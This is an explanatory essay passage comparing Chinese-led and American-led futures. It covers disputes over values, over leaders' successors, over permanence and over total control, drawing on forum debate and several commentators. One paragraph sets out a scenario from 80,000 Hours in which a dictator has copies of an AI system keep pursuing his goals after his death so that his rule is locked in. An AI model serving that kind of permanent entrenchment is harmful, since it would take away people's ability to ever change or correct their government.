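People could agree on all the facts about China and still rank a Party-led future and an American-led one differently, because they disagree about **what counts as value**. In an Effective Altruism Forum thread, *How confident are you that it's preferable for America to…*, one person finds the One Child Policy alarming even if it barely changed China's population, because the government felt entitled to decide how many children people had. Another stresses that China has eliminated malaria and nearly eliminated child malnutrition, while India, which was richer in the 1970s, still has both.

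People also disagree about **how far present leaders predict their successors**. Aschenbrenner treats the Party from Mao to Xi as a single regime. Many participants in the 2025 debate distinguish the United States from its current president, and one thinks the best argument for America is that someone better will replace Trump within four years. Few of them allow for a better successor to Xi. This is partly fair, since Americans will choose Trump's successor. But Chinese culture is not an obstacle to a freer China. A commenter cites a study by Christian Welzel of survey data from 87 countries, which found that differences between Asia and the West in support for personal autonomy and free expression disappeared after he controlled for education and access to information.

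**Permanence** matters most to Delaney and to people who worry about rare extremes. 80,000 Hours describes how a regime might achieve it. A dictator could order an AI system to pursue the same goals after the dictator's death, and keep many copies of it with error-correcting software to stop the goals from drifting. Without something like this, no system of government is likely to last. A Hong Kong Chinese contributor to the forum thread notes that a democracy with a 99% chance of surviving each period has less than a 1% chance of surviving 459 of them, or about 4,600 years if each period is a decade. The same calculation applies to dictatorships. Over a very long future, who leads first may matter less than whether anyone locks in their rule.

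**Total control** greatly changes Caplan's estimate, which falls from 5% to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease and rises to 25% if only one is left. On that view, a world in which the Party is only the strongest power is far safer than one it controls.

Most of these verdicts are personal judgements by people who do not specialise in China. Aschenbrenner worked on AI, Caplan is an economist, and many of the other arguments come from pseudonymous forum comments. Specialists such as Shih, Weiss and Doshi have mostly addressed narrower questions, like how the Party would handle a rival or what it wants abroad. Delaney asks whether he prefers an American lead only because he has more American friends and has spent more time in America, and says he hopes that is not the reason.
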